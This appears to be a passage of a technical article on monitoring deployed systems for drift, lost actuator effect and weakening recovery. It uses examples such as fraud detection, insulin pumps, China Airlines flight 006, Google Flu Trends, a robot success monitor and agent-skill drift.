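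If both false alerts and missed frauds count as errors, the shop's error rate rises from 4.9% to 12.9%. If the change comes after 1,000 labelled orders, s is about 0.0068 and the threshold is 0.049 + 3 × 0.0068, or roughly 0.069. DDM crosses it after about 200 more orders. If the change comes after 10,000 orders, the delay grows to about 570 orders, because the longer record of good results dilutes the new errors.

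ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, avoids this by discarding outdated results. It keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the two parts' error rates differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part and reports a change. With 10,000 old orders in the window and its confidence setting at 5%, ADWIN would report a change after about 400 new orders.

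The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) measures the gap between consecutive errors, which in the shop shrinks from about 20 orders to 8. As Khan and Sadaoui describe it, EDDM adds two standard deviations to the average gap and divides the total by the highest total so far. It issues a warning when this ratio falls below 0.95 and signals drift when it falls below 0.90. They recommend EDDM for gradual changes and DDM for sudden ones, but caution that EDDM gives more false alarms on noisy data.

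All of these detectors share a weakness, because the error rate is not the same as P(Y|X). Hinder and colleagues call the connection between a model's losses and real drift vague. At the shop, if new accounts went from 10% to 30% of orders and nothing else changed, the error rate would rise to 12.7%, almost the same as after the real drift. The error rate can also stay the same when P(Y|X) changes. Suppose 70% of flagged orders and 2.1% of the others became fraudulent. False alerts would fall from 40 to 30 per 1,000 orders and missed frauds would rise from 9 to 19, so the error rate would stay at 4.9% even though the shop missed about twice as many frauds.

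An auditor can avoid both mistakes by tracking the fraud rate separately for flagged and unflagged orders. This also helps locate the problem. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, found that every detector could identify when a change happened, but very few could identify how or where.

### Looking as often as you like

A single check with the sample of 20 has a 2% chance of a false alarm. If staff repeat the check every week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 67%. Checking the result after each label and stopping as soon as it seems bad also makes false alarms more likely.

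Sequential tests allow continuous looking. A simple one for the shop works like a bet against the claim that 60% of flagged orders are fraudulent:

1. Start with a total of 1.
2. Whenever a flagged order turns out to be honest, double the total. Honest orders make up 40% of flagged orders before the change and 80% after it, and 0.8/0.4 = 2.
3. Whenever one turns out to be fraudulent, divide the total by 3, because 0.2/0.6 = 1/3.
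4. Raise the alarm if the total ever reaches 50.

If the true fraud rate among flagged orders is still 60%, the average multiplier is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 1, so the bet neither gains nor loses on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the total has at most a 2% chance of ever reaching 50, however long the shop runs the test and however often staff look. The guarantee also holds if the true rate is above 60%. Statisticians call such a total an e-process.

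If the change has already happened when the test starts, the alarm comes after about 13 flagged orders on average. But a long healthy period before the change shrinks the total. After 20 typical orders (12 frauds and 8 honest ones), the total is about 1/2,000, and the test needs about 23 extra orders after a change to bring it back to 1. Resetting the total to 1 whenever it falls below 1 removes this delay and turns the test into a form of CUSUM, but the lifetime guarantee no longer holds. The shop could instead start a new total each month and accept a false alarm risk of up to 2% for each total.

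### When outcomes arrive late

The shop could phone 20 cardholders, but many organisations have to wait for the outcome. Fraud labels arrive 30 to 180 days after the decision and loan outcomes after 12 to 36 months, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*. If the shop handles 100 orders a day and relies on complaints that take 90 days, it will miss about 440 frauds before the first useful label arrives, compared with about 80 in an ordinary 90 days.

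*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a simulation in which a model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. No label-free monitor gave a reliable signal. A detector that received labels instantly raised an alarm soon after the decline began. When labels arrived a week late, the alarm came several simulation steps later, with each step lasting about 1.7 days. When labels were delayed by months or years, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes, the simulation ended before the detector raised an alarm.

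Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, proposes that organisations should at least measure how much they still know while they wait. The model scores the evidence from 0 to 1 on four dimensions:

- Completeness (C) is the share of decisions whose outcomes are confirmed.
- Freshness (F) falls as the latest confirmed labels get older. In the test it was e^(−0.02 × days).
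- Reliability (R) is the model's measured performance, here its F1 score.
- Representativeness (P) is how closely the current inputs resemble the reference data.

For fraud, the combined score is

S = A × (0.2C + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.2P)

The factor A is normally 1 but drops below 1 when completeness or reliability is below a minimum, so that good marks elsewhere cannot make up for a serious gap. A score of 0.8 or more counts as sufficient evidence, and one below 0.5 as insufficient.

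Solozobov tested the model on 590,540 online card payments from a public dataset, using the first 30 days to train a simple fraud classifier and five later 30-day periods to monitor it. With no added drift, the score fell from 0.52 after 30 days to 0.17 after 150 because labels became older and scarcer. In other runs, Solozobov altered the data and used label-free measurements to estimate the score. Adding random noise to three features made the estimate clearly different from the drift-free one in all five periods. Changing only the labels could not affect the estimate, because the inputs stayed the same. By the last period, the estimate was still 0.29, while the score based on true labels had fallen to 0.008.

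The changed labels were an unrealistic model of fraud. Solozobov relabelled fraudulent payments as legitimate until only 0.2% of payments were labelled fraudulent, which also lowered the overall fraud rate. If real thieves succeeded, the shop would still find plenty of fraud later. The classifier was weak, with an F1 of about 0.13, and the test used a minimum reliability of 0.15 instead of the usual 0.7. Solozobov chose the weights by judgement and tried only three of the seven proposed kinds of label-free measurement.

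I would not rely on the combined score, but two of its parts, completeness and freshness, are practical because an organisation can calculate them exactly from its own records, without guessing at any outcome. If the newest confirmed label is 90 days old, nobody has direct evidence that the cue worked last month.

Some outcomes can be estimated from early reports. If 40% of frauds normally come to light within ten days, the shop can multiply its ten-day count by 2.5 to estimate the total. Unflagged fraud would produce about 20 early reports per 1,000 orders after the change, up from about 4. The estimate assumes that customers still report fraud as quickly as they used to, and that the frauds they notice early resemble the rest.

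Sanderink tested early outcomes on a model that ranks shares by their expected return over 20 trading days. Comparing the rankings with returns partway through that period detected breakdowns a median of 25 trading days earlier than a slow average of final results did. Averages of the model's own uncertainty scores were barely better than chance at identifying bad days. These results come from simulations on past prices of at most 100 companies, and the model had failed its own acceptance test. A rule that stopped trading when the model's confirmed results were poor earned a lower return for its risk than trading throughout.

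### When the system changes the outcome

The system's own actions can also change the labels and make them misleading. Suppose the shop's table instead described a hospital where 60 of 100 flagged patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 40 of the cases. Only 20% of flagged patients then develop sepsis, the same result as if the cue had stopped working, although the system is working as it should.

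This is called performativity. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a hospital can avoid the problem by checking only the patients who received standard care and no extra treatment. Calculating an overall error rate for that group doesn't work, because doctors mostly give extra treatment to high-risk patients, so those left in the group have mainly low predicted risks. The error rate therefore reflects the doctors' choices as well as the quality of the model.

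They propose comparing untreated patients who have the same predicted risk, and prove that this works if either of two conditions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction (and, if the hospital chooses, the same other recorded facts), the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. The second is that doctors may choose sicker patients for treatment, but the resulting bias stays constant. For example, untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% might develop sepsis 20% of the time because doctors have already treated those who looked worst. If that 10-point gap doesn't change, a rise from 20% to 35% still indicates that the relationship between predicted risk and sepsis has changed.

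Feng and colleagues designed a version of CUSUM whose alarm limits adjust as the mix of untreated patients changes. In simulations, the alarm generally came later when doctors trusted the model more. The simulated drift was largest among high-risk patients, and doctors who trusted the model treated nearly all of them, leaving hardly any untreated high-risk patients in whom the drift could be detected. A standard alternative, which gives extra weight to the rare untreated patients who had a high chance of treatment, never detected the drift when trust was high.

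Feng and colleagues also applied the method to a model that predicts nausea after an operation, using data from 2,434 surgical patients in California. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the alarm came in late 2020. The pandemic had changed who was having surgery, and the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The alarm is consistent with concept drift, but it could also reflect a change in treatment that broke the method's assumptions. They assumed that the condition about treatment decisions held and could not test it. The allowed false alarm rate was 20%, and a retrained model reached an AUROC of only 0.59, so this is weak evidence that the method would work on a good model.

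### Random audits and misses found later

Neither condition helps if everyone in the risky group is treated. A shop that cancels every flagged order never learns which ones were honest. To find out, it can let one flagged order in 20 through at random and record what happens. Because the selection is random, the sample represents all flagged orders. At the original rates, this lets through about three fraudulent orders per 1,000 orders, and the shop needs 4,000 orders to collect 20 outcomes.

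A hospital can't withhold an effective treatment at random to check its software, but it can examine a random sample of patients whom the system did not flag. Some outcomes can also be checked safely in other ways. For example, a second doctor can review a scan without seeing the model's answer.

Errors that come to light later can set a limit on performance without any random sample. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, work this out for companies that remove harmful posts automatically. Let T be the number of violations that the system caught and C the number of confirmed misses, such as posts that it left up and staff removed after a user's report. There may be many more misses that nobody reported, so

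share caught ≤ T / (T + C)

In the shop, 10,000 orders produce 1,000 alerts, so the software can't have caught more than 1,000 frauds. If customers report 300 frauds among the unflagged orders, it caught at most 1,000/1,300, or 77%, so the old figure of 87% can no longer be right. If an audit shows that no more than 400 of the alerts were real, the limit falls to 57%. The limit is loose, since the true figure is 29%, but the shop can get it with very little effort.

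The limit holds even if the customers who complain aren't typical, because unreported misses can only make it looser. The shop can also check every day without raising the risk of a false alarm, since the number of confirmed misses only goes up. Agarwal and colleagues apply the same reasoning to wrongful removals. If a company removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal, its error rate is at least 4.7%, above a promised maximum of 3%. The rate would still exceed 3% even if a third of the reversals were made out of goodwill.

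However, the counts have to match, so each report must belong to one of the 10,000 orders, whenever it arrives, and T must include fraud that staff caught by other routes. The people who decide on complaints may also share the system's misunderstanding and reject valid ones. If only 100 customers report fraud, the limit is 91%, which neither confirms nor contradicts the old figure. Agarwal and colleagues at Meta insist that such a result is not clean. Their paper is theoretical, and nobody has yet shown how often real complaint records are complete enough to be useful.

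### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends to estimate how much flu there was in the United States sooner than official reports could. It used the volume of certain Google searches as the signal. The outcome it was predicting was the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported about two weeks later.

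Google Flu Trends missed the start of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and Google revised the model. According to a 2014 paper in *Science* by David Lazer and colleagues, the model's estimates were then too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and at one point in the 2012–13 season they were more than double the CDC's figure.

Lazer and colleagues suspected that flu searches had become a less reliable sign of flu partly because Google had changed its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting related search terms, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could increase flu searches even if flu cases hadn't risen. News coverage of a bad season may have had the same effect. The original model was also fragile because Google had chosen its search terms from 50 million candidates using only 1,152 data points, so some terms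 probably matched the flu season by chance. Google never published the full list of terms, so outsiders couldn't separate these causes.

Comparing the estimates with the CDC's figures would have shown whether they were wrong, with a delay of only two weeks. A limit on the inputs would not have, because high search volumes are normal in winter. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely and the weeks were independent, eight overestimates in a row would happen by chance 1 time in 256. Errors in flu estimates carry over from week to week, so a careful auditor would have waited for a longer run, but the actual run lasted about two years.

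Lazer and colleagues found that Google's estimates had an average error of 0.486 percentage points over the period they tested. Simply projecting the CDC's older figures forward gave an error of 0.311, and combining the two gave 0.232, so the searches still contained useful information when corrected against recent outcomes. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

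## Checking that actions still have their effect

A system can measure and predict correctly and still fail because its actions no longer have any effect. For example, an insulin pump may calculate the right dose and then push it through a cannula that has slipped out of the skin.

### Commands, execution and effects

Suppose an insulin pump's controller issues a command to give 2 units. The pump executes the command when its motor moves the plunger far enough to push out 2 units. The effect is how much lower the patient's glucose is than it would have been without the dose.

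Logs usually record only the command and its execution, because both happen inside the machine and a program can store them within seconds. The effect happens outside the machine over several hours and mixes with the effects of meals and exercise. Similarly, when an online shop's agent refunds a customer, the log may record the request and the payment service's confirmation, but not whether the money arrived.

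Most problems with insulin pumps seem to arise after the pump has carried out a command. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* found no problems with the accuracy of the pumps' delivery, but described failures of the infusion set (the tube and cannula) and of the skin site as common. *Detection of insulin infusion site failure* (Hughes et al., 2023) surveyed US pump users online, and 41.4% reported at least one such failure a month. That figure is high even allowing for the possibility that people who answer surveys in a diabetes community may have more trouble than most.

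Many of these failures don't trigger the pump's pressure alarm, according to *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*. If insulin leaks out beside the cannula, for example, little pressure builds up. The log then shows 2 units delivered to a patient who received almost none.

### How a controller uses up its reserve

Feedback hides a weak actuator much as it hides a biased sensor. Write u for the command, as a share of the actuator's full range, and k for the actuator's effectiveness, which is 1 when it is new. Then

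output = k × u

Suppose the task needs an output of 0.5, half of what the new actuator can deliver. The controller raises the command u until the output reaches 0.5, which happens at u = 0.5/k. At full command the actuator delivers k, which leaves a spare effect of k − 0.5.

| Effectiveness k | Command | Output | Spare effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 63% | 50% | 30% |
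| 0.6 | 83% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 40% | None; the output is 10 points short |

When effectiveness falls to 0.6, the controller raises its command to 83% and the output doesn't change. Spare capacity has dropped from 50% of the original capacity to 10%. The command slightly understates this loss, because 17% of its range is still free but each unit of command now has only 60% of its former effect.

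An auditor can recover the effectiveness by dividing the output by the command:

k = 0.5/0.833 = 0.6

The effect per unit of command is the quantity to track over time, because it falls as soon as the actuator starts to weaken, while the output stays flat until the actuator has no reserve left. The command is harder to interpret on its own, because it rises both when the actuator weakens and when the task calls for more output.

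### China Airlines flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747 with 274 people on board was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet when the outer engine on its right wing lost power. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses flight recorder data to reconstruct what followed.

With more thrust on the left than on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. Pilots correct this mainly with the rudder, the movable surface on the tail fin. The autopilot could not control the rudder, so it kept the wings level with the control surfaces on the wings, turning the pilots' control wheel further and further to the left.

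| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's maximum | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | Still at about the maximum | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

In the first 73 seconds of this table, the bank hardly changed, but the autopilot used up its remaining wheel movement of about 16°. After another 67 seconds, the aircraft was in a 64° bank. The aircraft was also losing speed, which made its control surfaces less effective. Correcting with the wing controls alone made it fly slightly sideways, which added drag and slowed it further.

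The captain was concentrating on the engine and then on the falling airspeed. The control wheel was turning in front of him, but he didn't regularly scan it as he did his instruments, and his hands were not on it. At 10:14:50 he disengaged the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The aircraft rolled onto its back and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. He regained control at about 9,500 feet, once he could see the horizon below the clouds, and landed in San Francisco. Two people were seriously injured, and the dive had torn large pieces off the tail.

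The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments properly. It named his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor, because the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". The engine failure was manageable. The same engine had lost thrust on two flights in the previous four days, and both crews restarted it at a lower altitude and carried on. The remedy in Boeing's training manual was to adjust the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred and then disengage the autopilot, which would have restored most of the reserve.

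An alert at 15° of wheel movement would have sounded by 10:13:10, at least 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its maximum and 100 seconds before the captain took over. An alert at 30° of bank would have sounded after 10:14:33, less than 17 seconds before he took over.

On flight 006, as in the calculation above, the command rose with no change in the result. The actuators were not worn, but the load on them had grown and the airflow had slowed.

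### Estimating the effect from ordinary operation

Passive estimation calculates the effect from records that the system produces anyway. It costs little and doesn't disturb the system. The difficulty is that other things usually affect the output too:

output = k × u + d

where d stands for everything else. Consider a heater that keeps a room at 20 °C. It runs harder on cold days, so over a winter its power might range from 500 to 2,000 watts while the temperature stays at 20. A program that simply compared power with room temperature would conclude that the heater has no effect.

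The engineer can fix this by including the outdoor temperature. Suppose the heater used 100 watts for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors last winter, and uses 167 this winter. If the room loses heat at the same rate as before, the heater's effectiveness has dropped to 60% of what it was last winter. But an open window could also explain the increase, and the engineer cannot tell from the records which explanation is right.

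Passive estimation also fails when the command hardly varies, because there is nothing to compare. It can be slow when the effect takes hours to appear.

### Detecting failed infusion sets

Pump researchers have tried passive estimation on exactly this problem. Howsmon, Cameron and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation*, look for patients whose glucose keeps rising although the pump has recorded plenty of insulin. Their program works as follows:

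1. It averages the patient's glucose over the last hour and over the last 24 hours. While the one-hour average is higher, it adds the difference to a running total, and it resets the total to zero when the one-hour average falls below the other.
2. It estimates how much insulin should be active in the blood, allowing for the time that insulin takes to get there from under the skin, and compares the same two periods.
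3. It raises an alarm if the running total exceeds 100 (in mg/dL times minutes), the estimated insulin is more than 40% above its daily average, and glucose is rising faster than a set rate.

Because the alarm compares a patient's glucose with their own last 24 hours, it doesn't depend on how well they usually control it. The total of 100 is easy to reach, since an hourly average 10 mg/dL above the daily average reaches it in ten minutes. The other two conditions therefore probably determine, in most cases, whether the alarm sounds.

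Howsmon and colleagues chose the settings on one set of patient records and tested them on two others. In *Machine Learning-Based Anomaly Detection Algorithms to Alert Patients Using Sensor Augmented Pump* (2022), Meneghetti and Del Favero later used machine learning for the same task, without needing patients to enter their meals.

| Study and data | Failures in the data | Share detected | False alarms per day | Timing |
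|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howsmon and colleagues, records used to choose settings | 23 | 71.8% | 0.28 | Median 262 minutes after the start |
| Same, first test | 15 | 73.3% | 0.27 | Median 210 minutes after the start |
| Same, second test | 10 | 71.4% | 0.28 | Median 280 minutes after the start |
| Meneghetti and Del Favero | 20 | 75% | 0.08 | About 2 hours before the patient changed the set |

A rate of 0.28 false alarms a day is about two a week. In the first set of records, which covers 353 patient-days, that comes to roughly six false alarms for every failure detected. The delays of three and a half to nearly five hours are long for a fault that can lead to ketoacidosis within hours. Glucose was typically between 264 and 300 mg/dL by the time of the alarm.

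The program was barely better than a simple glucose limit. On the first test records, an alarm set at 305 mg/dL also caught 73% of failures, with 0.33 false alarms a day and a median delay of 225 minutes. Some of the false alarms would still have been useful. Among patients who recorded their meals, 80.2% of false alarms came within two hours of eating, mostly because the patient had taken too little insulin for the meal.

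The results are hard to interpret for two reasons. Nobody knew exactly when each set had failed, so the researchers took the last low point in the glucose trace as the start. Clinical staff also replaced failing sets quickly. The missed failures had lasted 4.9 hours on average, compared with 10.6 hours for the detected ones. The program might have caught more of them given time, but it would have been unethical to leave patients with a failed set to find out.

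The method also depends on insulin acting at its usual speed. In patients who received hyaluronidase, which makes injected insulin act faster, the program detected only 44.4% of failures. A change in how fast insulin acts can therefore interfere with a test meant to find faults in the tube.

Nearly all these records came from patients who controlled their own pumps. An automatic controller's extra insulin might hide a failed set for longer, but it would also make the rise in recorded insulin easier to detect. Howsmon and colleagues had data from only ten infusion sets on an automated system. Two of the sets failed, and the program detected both. A later study, *Real-time Detection of Infusion Site Failures in a Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* (Howsmon, Baysal and colleagues, 2018), ran such a program live alongside automated pumps.

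Meneghetti and Del Favero's method raises a false alarm about once every 12 days, which is much easier to tolerate. But it was tested on only 20 failures, so its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%. The two studies also used different patients, so they don't compare the methods directly.

Engineers can also avoid some of the delay by measuring closer to the fault. *Development of a Real-time Force-based Algorithm for Infusion Failure Detection* describes a program that detects failed infusions by measuring force inside the pump. In animal experiments with 251 test doses, it had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 98%, better than the pressure thresholds in commercial pumps. A force sensor can respond while the pump is still delivering the dose, but it can't detect when insulin enters the tissue normally and then fails to lower glucose.

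### Testing with a small deliberate action

In an active test, the engineer changes the command slightly on purpose and measures the response. Suppose the engineer raises the command by δ in half of n test periods and lowers it by δ in the other half, choosing the periods at random. The estimate of effectiveness is

k = (average output when raised − average output when lowered) / 2δ

Because the order is random, the weather and other outside influences are unrelated to the changes, and their effects tend to average out. If the output otherwise varies from period to period with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the estimate is σ/(δ√n). With δ and σ both at 5% of capacity, 100 periods give a standard error of 0.1, which is small enough to distinguish an effectiveness of 0.6 from 1. If the engineer halves the size of the change, the test needs four times as many periods for the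 same precision.

A short burst of extra power can also distinguish a weak heater from an open window. The room's initial rate of warming depends on how much heat the heater adds, whereas an open window mainly affects the temperature the room eventually reaches.

Every test disturbs the system, and a test small enough to be harmless may have an effect too small to measure. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL over three hours. A test dose of a quarter of a unit should lower it by 10 mg/dL, but a small snack could raise it by more than that. The effect of a larger dose would be easier to measure, but the dose could push glucose too low if the infusion set is working.

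Feedback can also spoil the test, because the controller starts to cancel the change as soon as it affects the output. The engineer has to measure the response before the controller cancels it, or pause the controller. A test that raises the command is useless if the actuator is already at its maximum. A small test may miss a fault that matters only under load. For example, a partly blocked pipe can still carry a small flow.

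The flight engineer on flight 006 ran two active tests. When one engine failed to speed up, he moved its throttle back and forth, and the gauges correctly showed no response. During the dive he tested the other three engines the same way, saw no response, and concluded that they had failed too. The NTSB found that all three were running at idle. Engines speed up slowly in the cold air at that height, and he had not waited long enough, although the forces in the dive would have made a better test difficult. The aircraft still had electrical power from generators on those engines, a sign that they were running. To interpret a test, an engineer needs to know how long a healthy system takes to respond in the same conditions.

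### Actions on people

An action on people has no dial to measure, so an auditor has to compare how often the outcome happens with the action and without it:

effect = P(outcome given action) − P(outcome given no action)

Suppose a clinic texts appointment reminders to its patients, but withholds them from 500 patients chosen at random each year. In the first year, 90% of the reminded patients and 80% of the others attend, so the reminder raises attendance by 10 percentage points. The next year, the clinic adds evening appointments, which are easier to keep, and patients begin to ignore its texts. Attendance is still 90% among reminded patients but has risen to 89% among the others, so the reminder now raises attendance by only 1 percentage point.

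The number of messages, the delivery rate and the attendance in the clinic's log are unchanged. Only a comparison with the patients who were not sent messages shows that the messages' effect on attendance has dropped from 10 percentage points to 1. With 500 patients in that group, chance typically moves each year's estimate by less than 2 points, so it is unlikely to explain the drop.

The random choice matters because patients who never gave a phone number might differ from reminded patients in age or in how ill they are. If the clinic compared those two groups instead, their attendance might differ regardless of the reminders.

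Withholding texts caused about 50 more patients to miss their appointments in the first year. Withholding them from only 50 patients would cause about five missed appointments, but chance would then move the estimate by nearly 6 percentage points.

Many people would accept withholding a reminder to check whether it still works, but not withholding a treatment that prevents serious harm. Withholding an action is easiest to justify when people don't know whether it helps, or when going without it does little harm. The withholding should stop once it is clear whether the action helps.

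When withholding an action from some people is unacceptable, an organisation can still test its effect in other ways. If a new service can't start everywhere at once, the organisation can choose the order of places at random and compare those that have the service with those still waiting. It can also assign each person at random to one of two acceptable actions, such as a text or a phone call, although this measures only the difference between the two. If a program acts on everyone with a risk score above 50, an auditor can compare people who scored 51 with people who scored 49, but the result may not hold for people with much higher scores.

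### When a robot improves and its monitor gets worse

Measuring an effect also requires a reliable way to recognise it. Robot developers increasingly use vision-language models, which process images and text together, to decide whether a robot has completed its task. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an unchanged monitor of this kind can become less reliable as the robot improves.

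A simulated robot arm had to place a small cube in a tray and let go. One common failure was a "hover", in which the gripper still held the cube above the tray's floor. The monitor, a fixed model, received one picture from a low camera in front of the tray. The researchers trained the robot only on attempts that the simulator confirmed as successful, so the monitor did not influence the training. They ran 10,000 attempts with the trained robot and 10,000 with an untrained one.

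| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that ended in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the monitor passed as successes | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Attempts that ended in an undetected hover | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The last row is roughly the product of the two rows above it. Hovers became much rarer, so undetected hovers did too, even though the monitor missed a larger share of the hovers that still occurred.

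The cause was the tray's rim, which hid the gap beneath the cube from the camera when the cube hung below the rim. In a separate test, the monitor passed 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. Training removed more of the high hovers than the low ones, so the share below the rim rose from 31.3% to 52.6%. Within each height range, the monitor performed about the same before and after training, missing 86% of low hovers with the untrained robot and 90% with the trained one.

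An operator who relied on the monitor's old miss rate would therefore underestimate the remaining failures. The monitor rejected hovers in about 0.9% of the trained robot's attempts. If it still missed 31% of hovers, the true hover rate would be about 1.3%, but it was 1.8%.

The robot's improvement explains only part of the change. Guan and colleagues also used the same procedure to fit a version of the robot to all its attempts, good and bad. Its success rate stayed at 66.7%, but the monitor's miss rate rose to 41.4%. That rise was more than half of the total increase. The robot's controller also used the same height settings for releasing the cube and for holding it, so learning to release lower may have lowered the hovers as well. A robot controlled by a neural network might not have this link. The main result comes from one task, one monitor and one camera angle, and the trained robot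 produced only 175 hovers.

Developers should still test the monitor on failures from the current robot after each improvement, and report both how often failures go undetected and what share of them the monitor misses. A second camera can also help. In another experiment, the monitor selected the attempts used for training. In the setting where this worked worst, final success was 75.6% with one view and 94.0% with a second view added as a check.

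### Agent skills broken by outside changes

Software actions can stop working because someone else has changed the software they depend on. AI agents increasingly reuse "skills", written procedures for jobs such as setting up a server or running tests. A skill may name a web address, a version of a program or a way of logging in, and any of these can later change. The agent can then follow every step correctly and achieve nothing.

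*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces DriftBench, a benchmark of 880 pairs, each with a skill and a possible change. In 281 pairs, the change breaks something the skill relies on. A language model proposed 174 of these changes, and the other 107 come from real software updates. The remaining 599 pairs are controls, in which nothing changed or the change doesn't matter, such as a new version number in a comment.

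SkillGuard is a monitor that checks only the details a skill depends on. It uses a language model to separate these from details the skill only mentions. It raised no false alarms on the 599 controls. A simpler monitor that checked every address and version number had a false alarm rate of 40% and found only 30% of the harmful changes. SkillGuard found 76% of them with the best of five language models and 24% with the worst.

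Those detection rates come from a test in which SkillGuard received a list of what had changed, which a real user wouldn't have. In a more realistic test on 49 skills, it had to look for changes itself in public sources such as software registries. Changes had broken 22 of the skills. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, 12 of them correctly, and missed the other 10 broken ones. A second look showed that the two apparent false alarms were also real. A skill that passes the check may therefore still be broken, and changes to login methods or data formats are especially easy to miss.

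Fan and colleagues also had a language model repair the broken skills. When they told the model only that a skill was out of date, 10% of the repairs passed their check, compared with 78% when they told it which detail had failed. But the check only confirms that the new value appears in the text and the old one is gone, so a skill could pass without working again. For three skills with changed login methods, no repair passed even this check.

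Running the skill, known as a canary run, is a more direct test. In the benchmark, simulated canary runs found every harmful change without a false alarm, but a canary run needs an environment in which the whole skill can run. For a skill that sets up servers or sends payments, that means building a safe copy of the real systems, and a login that works in the copy may still fail in the real ones.

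## Checking that the system can recover

Recovery involves three separate abilities. The system has to correct small disturbances by itself, as an insulin pump usually does when a snack raises a patient's glucose. If a fault prevents this, such as a cannula slipping out, a fallback has to take over. Once the fault is repaired, somebody has to show that the system works again before it returns to service. A system can have one of these abilities and lack the others. For example, a pump may correct for snacks for years while the manual schedule that serves as its fallback goes out of date.

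### How quickly a disturbance fades

Let x(t) be the distance of some quantity from its normal level at step t, and suppose that

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

The number a is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later. The noise stands for new random disturbances, which average zero. With a = 0.5, half of a disturbance remains after one step and a quarter after two. The half-life h, the number of steps until half of it remains, follows from aʰ = 1/2:

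h = ln(1/2) / ln(a)

The value of a also determines how widely x varies. Write σ² for the variance of the noise and V for the variance of x. If V is the same from one step to the next, then V = a²V + σ², so

V = σ² / (1 − a²)

| a | Half-life in steps | Variance, as a multiple of the noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50.3 |

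The average of x is zero in every row, so an alarm on the average would reveal none of this.

A weakening actuator can raise a. Suppose a controller removes half of any deviation at each step, so a = 0.5. If the actuator loses four-fifths of its effectiveness, the same command removes only 10% of the deviation, and a rises to 0.9. The system still returns to its target, but it takes more than six times as long, so a second disturbance is more likely to arrive before the first has faded.

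When a reaches 1, disturbances never fade. Some systems approach this point gradually and then change abruptly, as when a clear lake turns murky. Their recovery slows beforehand, which is called critical slowing down. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) describes two signs of it, rising variance and a stronger correlation between each value and the one before (autocorrelation). In the model above, that correlation equals a, so an auditor can estimate a from ordinary records. With n readings, the standard error of the estimate is roughly √((1 − a²)/n). A hundred readings can distinguish 0.5 from 0.9, but not 0.85 from 0.9.

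### Can slowing down warn of a collapse?

*A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011) averaged 10,000 simulated runs for each of three kinds of abrupt change and found that autocorrelation rose before all three. In a single run, autocorrelation fluctuated so much that the trend was hard to read. This is a serious limitation because an operator has only one system to watch.

The warning can also come too late. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, consider a measurement that mixes a weakening part of a system with a stable part. In their model, the variance of the weakening part grows as 1/√D, where D is the remaining distance to the collapse. Suppose an alarm sounds when the total variance is 50% above its starting value:

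| Variance of the stable part at the start | Distance left when the alarm sounds |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Equal to that of the weakening part | 25% |
| Ten times that of the weakening part | 2.4% |

In the last row, the total starts at 11 units and has to reach 16.5, so the weakening part has to grow from 1 unit to 6.5. That happens when D falls to 1/6.5², or 2.4%, of its original value. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the absence of a warning does not rule out an approaching collapse. Monitoring the wrong quantity can remove the warning altogether. In another of their models, the variance of an object's position grows without limit as the collapse approaches, while the variance of its velocity doesn't change.

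Some collapses involve no slowing down. A single large shock can push a healthy system into a different state while a stays at 0.5, and *Anticipating regime shifts in gene expression* (2015) notes a debate about whether the usual signs can predict changes that noise causes. Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describes systems in which variance and autocorrelation fall before the change, so an alarm that responds only to a rise would miss it. They fall when the range of states from which the system can return gets narrower and its sides get steeper.

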